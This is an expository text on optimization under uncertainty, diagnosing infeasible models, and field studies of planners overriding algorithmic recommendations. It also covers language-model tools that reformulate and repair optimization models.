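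The bound depends heavily on customers ordering independently. A heat wave that raised all 400 orders together would overwhelm the depot, and the bound would not apply. Past orders can show whether customers tend to order more in the same weeks, if the records include enough of those weeks. The planner can't determine from those records whether a 1% risk of failing to deliver is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm a missed delivery would do, which is greater for insulin than for garden furniture.

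### Planning with scenarios

Stochastic programming uses probabilities and usually minimizes the average cost. A two-stage model separates what the company must decide now from what it can decide after it learns the uncertain values:

$$\min_x \; c^\top x + \mathbb E\,[\,Q(x, \xi)\,].$$

Here $x$ is the plan made now, $c^\top x$ its cost, $\xi$ the uncertain values, and $Q(x,\xi)$ the lowest cost of dealing with those values once the plan is fixed.

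Suppose the company pays 1 for each unit of capacity it books in advance and 6 for each unit it has to send in an emergency van. According to its records, each of its four customers orders 13 units in one week out of five and 10 in the others, so total orders average 42.4 units a week. The best amount to book depends on whether the customers' high orders come in the same weeks.

| Capacity booked | Average cost if customers order independently | Average cost if all four order high in the same weeks |
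|---|---|---|
| 42.4 | 48.3 | 53.9 |
| 46 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| 52 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The best capacity is 46 if customers' demands are independent and 52 if they rise and fall together, even though each customer's own record is the same in both cases. The value of the stochastic solution, which is the saving from planning for the whole range of scenarios instead of the average, is 1.8 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Wrongly assuming independence would cost the company 1.2 a week, while wrongly assuming that demands rise and fall together would cost 5.5.

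Real problems usually have too many possible outcomes to list. The modeler can instead draw a sample of scenarios from past data or a simulation and minimize the average cost over them, a method called sample average approximation. The model needs a separate copy of the second-stage variables for each scenario, so a thousand scenarios make it roughly a thousand times as large. A plan fitted to a small sample also tends to cost more than the model estimated, as with the optimizer's curse.

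To keep the model small, modelers often merge similar scenarios and add up their probabilities. With four customers who each order either 10 or 13, there are 16 combinations but only five different totals, so the depot model can use five scenarios without losing anything. If depot B served two of the customers, it would matter which ones ordered more, and some of the merged scenarios would no longer be equivalent. Whoever merges the scenarios therefore has to know what decision they will be used for.

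Random sampling can also miss rare events. An event that happens in 1% of weeks has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 weeks. A sales manager who knows that customer 2 is planning a big promotion can add that scenario by hand, but then has to guess its probability.

Ben-Tal and colleagues think stochastic programming makes sense when the data really are random, their distribution can be identified, and the people affected accept a probabilistic guarantee. A call center meets these conditions, because it handles thousands of calls and a 2% risk of a long wait means that about 2% of callers wait too long. But someone saving for retirement relies on a pension fund only once, and may not be comforted that the fund would do well in 95% of possible futures. Ben-Tal and colleagues also point out that estimating the joint distribution of many quantities usually takes an unrealistic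 amount of data. Their own field is robust optimization, but they describe it and stochastic programming as complementary.

### When the probabilities are uncertain too

Distributionally robust optimization is a compromise between the two. The modeler starts from the frequencies in the data, considers every probability distribution within some distance of them (a "ball"), and minimizes the average cost under the worst distribution in the ball.

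Suppose emergency vans cost 4 per unit instead of 6, and the company has records for 100 weeks. In 20 of those weeks, all four customers ordered 13 units each, and in the other 80 they each ordered 10. Booking the extra 12 units pays off only if the probability of a high week is above 25%. The observed frequency is 20%, so the company would book 40 units if it treated that frequency as the true probability.

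One method that Gorissen and colleagues describe sets the radius with a statistical test. If $\hat p_k$ is the observed frequency of outcome $k$ in $N$ weeks, a common version of the ball contains all probabilities $p_k$ for which

$$N \sum_k \frac{(p_k - \hat p_k)^2}{\hat p_k} \le \chi^2.$$

The threshold $\chi^2$ comes from a standard table and depends on the number of outcomes and the confidence level. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, it is 3.84.

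| Weeks of records | Confidence level | Highest probability of a high week in the ball | Capacity booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 22.7% | 40 |
| 100 | 95% | 27.8% | 52 |
| 400 | 95% | 23.9% | 40 |

More data shrinks the ball, so with 400 weeks of records the company can stop paying for the extra capacity. With only 100 weeks, the plan depends on whether the modeler sets the confidence level to 50% or 95%. Statisticians often use 95% out of habit, and a transport manager may never learn that this habit determined how much capacity the company booked.

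This ball only changes the probabilities of outcomes already in the data, so a week in which everyone orders 16 units stays impossible. A Wasserstein ball can include such a week because it contains every distribution that can be made by moving past outcomes no more than a set average distance, called the radius. A radius of 0.2 units allows one week in a hundred to move from a total of 40 units to 60. Modelers often choose the radius that does best on data they have set aside. That is a reasonable test for ordinary variation, but it can't prepare the company for an event that has never been recorded.

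*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) warns that a plan is robust only with respect to the set used to make it. In one example, a plan built with a budgeted set was less robust than an ordinary sample-average plan when judged by a different set, based on a statistical distance like the one above.

### Are robust plans too cautious?

The usual objection to robust optimization is that the worst case rarely happens and preparing for it wastes money. In the example with independent customers, full protection costs 5.5 more per week than the best plan, an increase of about 12%. Protection made the NETLIB solutions only slightly worse, but that doesn't answer the objection, because it covered errors of 0.1% and demand can easily vary by 30%. Gorissen and colleagues, who favor the method, admit that its practical use has lagged behind its potential.

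Some of the excess caution comes from mistakes in modeling. Suppose ten independent, normally distributed quantities affect a constraint, and the company wants the constraint to hold 95% of the time. A modeler might choose a ball that contains the true values 95% of the time, which has a radius of 4.3 standard deviations. But the constraint also holds for many values outside the ball, so a radius of about 1.6 is enough. The larger ball makes the safety margin 2.6 times as big as it needs to be.

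Two formulations that are equivalent without uncertainty can stop being equivalent once the modeler adds it. Gorissen and colleagues give the example $(2 + \zeta)x \le 1$, where $x \ge 0$ and $\zeta$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst case is $\zeta = 1$, so $x$ can be at most ⅓. Modelers often turn such a constraint into an equation by adding a variable $s \ge 0$ for the unused part, which gives $(2 + \zeta)x + s = 1$. This is harmless in an ordinary linear program, but if $x$ and $s$ must be fixed before $\zeta$ is known, the equation can hold for every $\zeta$ only if $x = 0$.

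Another reply to the objection is that many decisions can wait. Adjustable robust optimization lets later decisions depend on what has happened by then, as a dispatcher's would. Gorissen and colleagues give a small example with three whole-number decisions, in which the guaranteed profit rises from 29 to 31 if two of them can wait until one of the uncertain numbers is known.

Plans with the same worst case can also differ greatly in ordinary conditions, and a standard robust model does not distinguish between them. Modelers can address this by solving the model a second time, keeping the guarantee fixed and improving the results elsewhere. Gorissen and colleagues did this after dividing the range of the uncertain number into ten parts. The overall guaranteed profit stayed at 31, while the average guaranteed profit across the ten parts rose from 32.5 to 64.3.

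Ben-Tal and colleagues also defend caution by noting that engineers often make the parts of a railroad bridge 30% to 50% thicker than their calculations require, to allow for errors in the model and rare conditions. This argument is good for bridges, whose failure can kill people, but much weaker for a delivery company that can hire another van. How cautious a plan should be therefore depends on what happens when it fails and who bears the loss.

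### Automating the choice

*Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) says that decision makers usually lack the expertise to determine the size of the uncertainty. It proposes a single plan that does well on average over a range of sizes. This spares the decision maker from choosing a size, but it gives mild and extreme uncertainty equal weight. *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization* (2016) instead produces a short list of plans for different sizes and lets the decision maker pick one. This seems more useful, because a manager who has no opinion about $\Gamma$ may still have one about paying for six more units of capacity.

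Other methods derive the set from data. *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2021) builds ellipsoids from past observations. *Data-driven optimization of processes with degrading equipment* (2018) notes that bounds calculated in advance, such as Bertsimas and Sim's, can be overly conservative. It favors searching for the smallest set whose plan stays feasible with a required probability, using simulation to estimate the plan's actual probability. This would avoid the useless 61% figure for four customers, but people still have to supply the required probability and a realistic simulation.

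Language models can now do most of the algebra. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash small linear programs with box, budgeted and more general polyhedral uncertainty sets and asked it to rewrite them as finite problems. It got 87.5% right, and 97.4% when given eight reusable lessons drawn from its mistakes on practice problems. Every task specified the uncertainty set, so the test did not involve choosing one.

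A later system from much of the same team does even better. *RobustOPT* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer DeepSeek model on 256 problems, which also included ellipsoids and distributionally robust models. With reasoning turned on and no list of lessons, it solved 255 and ran out of time on the other. These problems had only two to eight decisions, but the system also solved all 40 problems that it was given as written descriptions, some with 50 to 80 decisions.

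*DAOpt* (2025) describes a system in which a language model identifies the uncertain quantities from a description and data. RobustOPT instead asks the user what to protect against. When Jin and colleagues left this out of four problem descriptions, the system asked about it every time. In one of the four, a company divides 20 blocks of work among five sites whose costs depend on several common factors, and the description didn't say which combinations of factors were possible. If the factors can't all reach their extremes together, the best plan has a worst-case cost of 8,389 yuan. If they can, that plan could cost 10,336 yuan, and the company should move almost 8 of the 20 blocks to other sites, which lowers the worst case to 9,761 yuan. The researchers answered the system's question themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a manager would know which case applies.

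## Finding what is wrong with a model

The solver's result is often the first sign that a model is wrong. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver reports that no solution exists. If the modeler has left something out, the solver may return a plan that nobody would carry out. A wrong model can also produce a plan that looks sensible, and the error is then harder to notice.

Suppose the depot company adds two rules. The warehouse manager says a depot can serve at most three customers, and the finance director will pay for only one depot:

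$$\sum_i y_{iA} \le 3x_A, \qquad \sum_i y_{iB} \le 3x_B, \qquad x_A + x_B \le 1.$$

Each rule is reasonable, but together they leave one of the four customers without a delivery, so the model is infeasible (it has no solution). The conflict is easy to see here, but a real model may have thousands of constraints, and the solver's basic message is only that they can't all hold.

### Isolating the conflict

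According to OR in OB World's *Why Is My Model Infeasible* (2010), infeasibility comes from a conflict among two or more constraints, so it doesn't help to ask which one is to blame. Constraints here include limits on single variables and whole-number requirements. An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS) is a set of constraints that no solution can satisfy together, but removing any one of them leaves a set that has a solution.

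The depot model now has 15 constraints, not counting the limits on single variables. Seven of them form an IIS: the four that require a delivery to each customer, the two capacity limits and the limit of one depot. The other eight, which stop closed depots from making deliveries, are not part of the conflict.

A simple way to find an IIS is the deletion filter, which Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, traces to work from 1989:

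1. Remove one constraint and check whether the rest have a solution.
2. If they do, put the constraint back, because the conflict depends on it.
3. If they still don't, discard the constraint for good.
4. Continue until every constraint has had its turn. The ones that remain form an IIS.

In the depot model, the filter discards all eight constraints about closed depots because the model stays infeasible without them. It then removes customer 1's delivery constraint. One depot can serve the other three customers, so the model becomes feasible and the filter puts the constraint back. The same happens with each of the remaining six constraints.

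For an LP, this usually takes a small fraction of the time the solver needed to detect the infeasibility, because each test is almost the same problem as the last. For a MILP, each test can require a full branch-and-bound search, and some searches never end, as with Bixby's toy problem. The software then has to stop the test and keep the constraint, marked "dubious", so the final set may be larger than necessary.

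A model with several conflicts needs several rounds because the filter finds only one IIS at a time. The order of the tests determines which one it finds. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver* notes that the modeler can end up with different final models depending on which limits they relax.

### Proving that no plan exists

An infeasible LP also has a short proof of its infeasibility, called a Farkas certificate after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. The proof gives each constraint a multiplier that is zero or positive. If one writes every constraint with a "≤", multiplies it and adds up the results, the variables cancel and a false statement remains. In symbols, $Ax \le b$ has no solution exactly when some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

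$$\lambda^\top A = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda^\top b < 0.$$

For the depots, the multiplier is 3 for the one-depot limit and 1 for the other six constraints in the IIS:

$$\begin{aligned}
-\textstyle\sum_i (y_{iA} + y_{iB}) &\le -4 \\
\textstyle\sum_i y_{iA} - 3x_A &\le 0 \\
\textstyle\sum_i y_{iB} - 3x_B &\le 0 \\
3x_A + 3x_B &\le 3 \\[2pt]
\hline
0 &\le -1
\end{aligned}$$

Anyone can check this sum without trusting the solver. The constraints with positive multipliers always contain an IIS, so software can discard the others at once and run the slower deletion filter on what remains.

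Adding up constraints can also make a conflict easier to understand. Chinneck shows an IIS from a network model, made up of five limits on single flows and 22 equations that balance the flow at different points. Added together, the equations require four flows to bring in at least 60,342 units, but the limits on those flows add up to only 53,886.

A MILP has such a certificate only if its LP relaxation is also infeasible. Suppose the modeler had written the capacity limits with 3 on the right-hand side instead of $3x_A$ and $3x_B$. Half-opening both depots and serving two customers from each would then satisfy the relaxation. The full model would still be infeasible, but only because of the whole-number requirement, so no sum of this kind could prove it.

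### Letting constraints stretch

Elastic relaxation lets the solver violate constraints. The modeler adds a variable $e_i \ge 0$ to each constraint, so that $g(x) \le b_i$ becomes $g(x) - e_i \le b_i$, and replaces the objective with minimizing the total violation $\sum_i e_i$. The solution then shows a set of violations with the smallest total that would make a plan possible.

The elastic filter uses this to search for an IIS. After each round, it makes the stretched constraints firm again, so the solver has to stretch others. Once no solution is left, the firm constraints contain at least one IIS. The number of rounds is at most the size of the smallest IIS, which is seven for the depots. The firm constraints can also include parts of other conflicts, so the deletion filter may be needed to reduce them to a single IIS.

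In the relaxed depot model, the smallest violation is ⅓, which the solver achieves by opening one and a third depots. If the number of open depots must be whole, the smallest violation is 1. Skipping a customer, sending a fourth customer to the open depot, and opening the second depot each give a violation of 1, so the solver may return any of the three.

Even this tie depends on the units. If the modeler measured capacity in packages and each customer received 50, a fourth customer would count as a violation of 50, and the solver would choose something else. Weights on the violations can correct for this, but the company has to supply them.

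### Which constraint is wrong?

Dropping any one of the seven constraints makes the depot model feasible again. The cheapest plans are then:

| Constraint dropped | Cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to one customer | One depot serves the other three | 160 |
| Capacity of A | A serves all four | 200 |
| Capacity of B | B serves all four | 200 |
| Only one depot | Both open and serve two each | 240 |

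A program that looked for the cheapest repair would abandon a customer, but the company might prefer to rent more space at A, or the finance director might pay for B after hearing about the problem. The mathematics can't show which constraint is wrong, because all seven are equally necessary to the conflict. The documentation of the solver SCIP lists three possible causes of an infeasible model: an error in the data, an incorrect formulation, or requirements that really can't all be met. Any of these could produce the same IIS, so the solver can't detect, for example, that the warehouse manager typed 3 instead of 30.

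Since 2003, CPLEX has let modelers steer the search by giving constraints different weights, so that it tends to look for a conflict among the ones they trust least. A constraint that appears in many conflicts can still be correct, though it seems natural to suspect it because removing it may fix them all. A plant's physical capacity, for example, could be correct and appear in every conflict.

### Three commitments that could not all hold

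DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes what happened when planners at one of the world's largest manufacturers saw such a conflict. Dozens of them had been planning production in separate spreadsheets, which a coordinator reconciled by hand. When their assumptions clashed, somebody would quietly adjust a forecast or pressure a supplier.

In one meeting, a planner said the plant had to make at least 600 units of a popular product. Another said no product could exceed 40% of the plant's output, and a third said the plant could make at most 1,000 units. The solver found the model infeasible. DeJans then had the solver find the smallest set of conflicting constraints, which was these three. The planner responsible for the product eventually said that the 600-unit minimum might be flexible if some customer commitments could move to the next month.

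Everyone in the room could work out that 40% of 1,000 is 400, so the calculation was hardly necessary. DeJans thinks it still helped because the solver was neutral, so nobody had to accuse a colleague of being unreasonable. A planner resolved the conflict by pointing out that some customers might wait, which was not in the model.

DeJans also used a weighted form of elastic relaxation to show what each protected constraint cost. One constraint, a minimum purchase from a supplier agreed three years earlier, was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle. The procurement manager had not known this and removed it the same afternoon. Other such rules reflected real risks, so a high cost alone doesn't show that a rule is obsolete.

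DeJans reports that, over two years, the new system made room for more than 40,000 extra units a year and raised profit by almost $400 million. The figures are approximate, and the company is anonymous. DeJans worked on the project and lists the solver company Gurobi as his affiliation. The project also introduced several other tools, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from finding conflicts.

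### Dantzig's diet

In the early 1950s, Dantzig used a linear program to plan his own diet because his doctor had told him to lose weight. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes his 1990 account of the model, which had more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Dantzig wanted to feel as full as possible, so he maximized the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He told his wife, Anne, to cook the foods in the computer's solution.

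| What the diet included | What was wrong | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar a water content of zero | Dantzig removed vinegar |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | The model had no limit on salt | At most three cubes a day |
| Two pounds of bran a day | The model had no limit on bran | Anne allowed a couple of cupfuls |
| Two pounds of molasses a day | The limit on bran did not cover similar foods | Anne took over the diet |

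The computer recommended vinegar because of an error in the data, and made its other absurd recommendations because the model lacked constraints. Dantzig tried four bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements did not limit salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Anne then put him on a diet of her own, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

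Dantzig wrote this almost forty years later and may have embellished it. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook chapter that retells the story but reduces the vinegar to several liters, calls its truth "not entirely out of the question". But anyone can reproduce the effect. In the chapter's own example, a restaurant wants the cheapest mix of carrots, cabbage and pickled cucumbers that adds enough vitamins and fiber to a dish. The solution costs 7 cents and contains 290 grams of cucumber, because the restaurant has a cellar full of pickles it can't sell. Limiting the cucumber to 100 grams would raise the cost to 9 cents.

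### Learning from a bad plan

Dantzig's experience suggests a general procedure. The modeler solves the model, shows the plan to people who know the situation, asks why they wouldn't accept it, adds what was missing and solves again. This works because people often recognize a violation of a rule they would never have thought to state. The doctor knew that too much salt was bad, but didn't mention it until the plan included 200 bouillon cubes.

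The question "why" matters because a rejected plan is compatible with many explanations. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, give the example of a manufacturer that makes $x$ motors and assembles $y$ machines. The model is

$$\text{maximize} \quad 2x + 5y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x + 3y \le 10, \quad x + y \le 4,$$

with both numbers whole and not negative. The best solution is to assemble three machines and make no motors. A planner changes this to two of each. The missing rule is that every machine needs a motor, or $x \ge y$, but a limit of two machines would also lead to the planner's answer. That limit would be wrong as soon as the factory expanded. Software that learns only from corrections made after deployment has to guess between such rules, whereas a modeler can ask the planner. Anne's limit on bran was also too narrow, and the solver immediately switched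 to molasses.

Drossman and colleagues' simulated conversations about school start times provide some evidence that proposals draw out requirements. Language models played principals, parents and other stakeholders with hidden preferences, while another language model proposed schedules for ten schools. The conversations reached the best possible schedule 65% of the time, compared with 17% after a single exchange, even when the simulated stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start. But these stakeholders had fixed preferences and a tool for scoring each proposal, whereas real people may notice less or change their minds.

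### Why a better solver finds more gaps

Let $F$ be the set of plans the model allows and $S$ the smaller set that people would accept. If $f$ is the cost and

$$\min_{x \in F} f(x) \;<\; \min_{x \in S} f(x),$$

then every optimal solution of the model lies outside $S$. An exact solver will therefore always return an unacceptable plan. A weaker method might stop at a plan that costs more but happens to be acceptable, and the gap would go unnoticed.

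DeJans's first model maximized profit, but its plans changed production sharply from month to month. The planners had always smoothed their plans by hand and thought of this as common sense rather than a second objective. With the better optimizer, the modelers had to write this preference into the model. They made the model maximize profit first, then choose the plan with the smallest swings in production among those with nearly the highest profit.

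However, the solver exposes a gap in the model only when exploiting it improves the objective. A missing rule that doesn't affect the cheapest plan stays hidden until prices or demand change. Someone also has to recognize that the plan is bad, so it matters who reviews it. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is absurd, but only someone who knows about customer 3's afternoons would object to serving that customer from A.

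### Language models as troubleshooters

In the 1990s, *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis* gave algorithms the job of isolating a conflict and left "humans or artificially intelligent assistants" to explain it. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) have since built such an assistant, *OptiChat*, a chatbot that answers questions about a finished model. If the model is infeasible, the chatbot finds an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) of constraints, explains it in ordinary language and can calculate the smallest change that would make the model feasible.

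The chatbot handled 89.7% of infeasibility questions correctly with either OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or o3. Without ready-made functions for tasks such as finding an IIS, GPT-4.1 got none right and o3 got a third right. The chatbot took less than a minute to describe an infeasible model and diagnose it, while graduate students and postdocs estimated they had needed 23 to 55 minutes. But the example question for this category asks how much to increase production capacity, so the user has already chosen what to change. Chen and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that can't reach 99% purity, where improving the reaction may be impossible but a customer might accept a less pure product.

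An assistant can also use an IIS to explain why a feasible model's solution left out some alternative. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) add the user's alternative to the model, require a result at least as good as the original, and find the resulting conflict. If the depot company's original model were also required to open both depots at a total cost of no more than 200, the conflict would be that the depots alone cost 200, which leaves nothing for deliveries. On project scheduling and degree planning, language models gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors when they received the conflict in a structured form.

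Repairing the model without help is harder. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) inserted errors into supply-chain LPs. They gave language models a description of the intended model, access to IISs and up to 20 steps to restore feasibility. A repair also had to pass checks based on inventory theory, such as whether orders fluctuate too much.

| System | Problems repaired and passing the checks |
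|---|---|
| Average of 22 general models | 21.3% |
| Best general models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 42.2% |
| Small models trained for this task | 81.7% |

Much stronger general models have come out since, but the pattern of failures is still informative because an IIS often pointed away from the error. The top general models tested fixed 63% to 77% of cases when the IIS led directly to the faulty constraint, but at most 7% when the error was inflated demand or a wrong time period, which shows up in constraints elsewhere in the supply chain.

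Roughly a quarter of the repairs that restored feasibility failed the checks. Much of this came from three models that had trouble with the required format, and the other 19 had an average failure rate of about 13%. A typical danger is a repair that relaxes a capacity limit so far that a warehouse can order ten times what it can handle. Ao and colleagues could catch such repairs because they had written down what a sensible plan looks like. They expect companies with other priorities to need different checks.

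When a language model writes both an optimization model and the checks for it, it may make the same mistake in both. *VERAS* (2026) describes a surgery schedule in which the optimization model and the checks both left out the fact that operating rooms share equipment. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) describes another method, which changes a number in the requirements and looks for a missing constraint if the optimal cost stays the same. This method can't reveal a rule that the requirements never mentioned, and the cost may also stay the same when the constraint is present but has room to spare.

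Automatic repair is also risky when the requirements truly contradict each other. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool that writes optimization models and normally responds to infeasibility by having the language model revise the formulation and try again. No faithful revision can resolve a true contradiction, so the tool should instead find the conflict and tell the user. *AWARE-US* (2026) proposes that assistants infer from the conversation which requirement a user would rather give up. At the manufacturer, that would have meant guessing that some customers could wait a month.

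## When planners reject the recommendation

Inspecting a model before deployment can't reveal every gap in it, so many companies let planners override its recommendations by changing or rejecting them. Sometimes the planner knows something the model omits, as when a dispatcher moves customer 3's delivery to the morning. At other times the planner is wrong, and the company would have done better to follow the model. The records often look the same in both cases because they show only what the solver recommended and what the planner did instead.

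Comparing the results of overridden and accepted recommendations doesn't show whether overriding helps, because planners choose what to override. If a dispatcher changes only the difficult routes, those routes may run late more often than the rest even if every change helped. The best evidence comes from companies that ignored some overrides at random.

### Car parts and fashion discounts

An American car parts retailer used software to flag slow-selling products for removal from its stores. The buyers responsible for the stock rejected more than half of the software's suggestions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) compares stores where the retailer followed the buyers' overrides with stores where it ignored them, and finds that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

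George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) adds that the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. For products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because most of the products were older. New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but buyers can ask manufacturers how the parts are selling to car dealers, who use them for warranty repairs. This explanation comes from interviews, and the experiment didn't test it directly.

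*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two similar experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can replace it with a bigger discount, but theirs has to be the same in every country. In each experiment, Zalando blocked the managers' discounts on randomly chosen products. The results below are for products that managers had tried to discount further.

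| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides blocked | Only from the half predicted to do worst | All |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% looks large partly because the starting profit was probably small. Zalando based the predictions on its own forecasts, comparing the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's. In the second experiment, blocking the overrides with better predicted results reduced profits. Blocking the others seemed to increase profits, but the increase was not statistically significant.

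Zalando could therefore use the forecasts to decide which overrides to accept. It would reject some good ones, because a forecast that doesn't account for a new trend may give a low score to a manager who does. Managers also often cut prices to clear excess stock, and a two-week experiment may not measure all of the benefit of having less stock later.

### When the model leaves out a cost

Overrides can also expose a fault in the objective. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets where software advised managers on what to order. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. How much they did so depended on factors such as shelf space and case size relative to normal demand.

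The researchers concluded that the managers were accounting for the work of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from having products on the shelf, both of which the software ignored. They then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock.

Store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) also changed the timing of orders. They delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. The study suggests that behavioral bias may be the cause. Either explanation could be right for the stores it was based on, so a company can't classify an override from repeated date changes alone.

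The car-parts result seems to hold more widely. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, says managers improved forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, but could make them worse when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. Hosseini Dolatabad, in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, gives the example of store managers who change computed staff schedules because they know which employees work well together. The article says these changes often improve performance but gives no figures.

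### Old habits at Zara

The fashion chain Zara had software that recommended prices for its clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that a pilot in two countries in 2008 increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed only 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46% in countries with franchises. The software's median recommended price cut in a given week was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

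Before the software arrived, managers had cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. They apparently kept doing so. For each additional week that the stock would last, the probability of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points. The old rule makes sense for getting rid of clothes, but leaving a few unsold sometimes earns the most revenue. The managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to prefer it.

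Zara tried to fix this by changing what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added a measure of the revenue they had earned so far, which had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the same measure from the year before, so managers could tell whether their current figure was good. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores. The increase was largest, at about 15 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had been least compliant.

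If the managers had been acting on private knowledge, a reminder of last year's revenue should have made little difference. Its effect is decent evidence that many of the overrides came from habit or from misunderstanding the goal. But Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, and the study didn't measure whether individual overrides lost money, so some of them may have been good decisions.

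Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, including ones that outperform them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca summarize several experiments on it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can make small changes to its output, and later work found that aversion grows with uncertainty. A company might therefore tolerate some slightly harmful changes if its planners would otherwise ignore the software.

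In other experiments, people instead preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, even when the algorithm was wrong. Hosseini Dolatabad notes that employees may also go along with a recommendation because disagreeing feels professionally risky. A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

### Instructions that are hard to follow

Some people depart from a plan because they can't carry it out as written. At the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software specifies which box workers should use and the order in which to pack the items. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's slides on the study, roughly three quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and switching increased packing time by 50%.

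Sun and colleagues think some workers had information that led them to a better solution than the algorithm's. Others were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. A tight arrangement can be geometrically correct but too fiddly for a worker with a queue of orders.

The researchers trained a program to predict which packages would lead workers to switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm to test this. On the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential savings at more than $2.6 million a year.

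The original algorithm in effect assumed that workers would follow its instructions exactly. Sun and colleagues improved it by adding a model that predicts what workers would do.

### How to tell knowledge from error

The clearest way to test overrides is to ignore some at random, as the car-parts retailer and Zalando did. Overrides also became an issue at Amazon in 2026, when it was testing software that assigns warehouse workers to different areas. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which relies on reporting by Business Insider, says managers repeatedly overrode the software and found loopholes to add staff hours. One complained that it didn't account for employees' individual strengths and weaknesses.

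*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, covers the same reporting and quotes an internal Amazon document arguing that nobody can really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. Amazon disputes the overall account and says it is testing the software in only a few warehouses, where managers still make the final decisions.

The document is partly right, since if managers never follow a plan, nobody can see how it would have worked. But if Amazon enforced the plan everywhere, it couldn't see how the managers' own decisions would have worked. Enforcing the plan in a random selection of warehouses or shifts would let Amazon see both.

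A trial like this takes time, and it would be reckless where a bad plan could hurt someone, as on a hospital ward. The field studies suggest some cheaper checks:

- Ask the planner for the reason and where it came from. The dispatcher can name customer 3, and someone can call the customer.
- Check how much relevant data the model had. An override on a new product deserves more trust than one on a product with ten years of sales.
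- Look for what predicts the overrides. In the supermarkets it was handling work, a real cost that the software ignored. At Zara it was how long the stock would last, which the managers' old rule depended on.
- Find out whether the planner gains from the change. A manager who keeps extra staff may protect one area's productivity at the expense of the rest of the warehouse.
- Show the planner what the change would cost, with something to compare it to. A planner who then withdraws it probably had no private information.

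The size of a planner's change to the recommendation is a poor guide to whether the change helps. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which only small changes helped and another in which only large ones did.

### Working backward from a correction

If planners' changes do contain knowledge, the company can try to add it to the model. The entries in Amazon's 2021 routing challenge did this by imitating experienced drivers. They scored well when their routes resembled the drivers' routes, so the results don't show which of the drivers' departures from the shortest route were worth copying. The delivery data from Shanghai suggest that many such departures would not be worth copying.

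Imitating people can still be useful. The thesis *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* describes a metal retailer where software learned each salesperson's pricing from past decisions, then recommended prices to that salesperson. Huelden and colleagues cite research of this kind in which the recommendations increased profits. One possible reason is that the software applies a person's usual policy more consistently than the person does. But imitation doesn't explain why the salesperson chose those prices.

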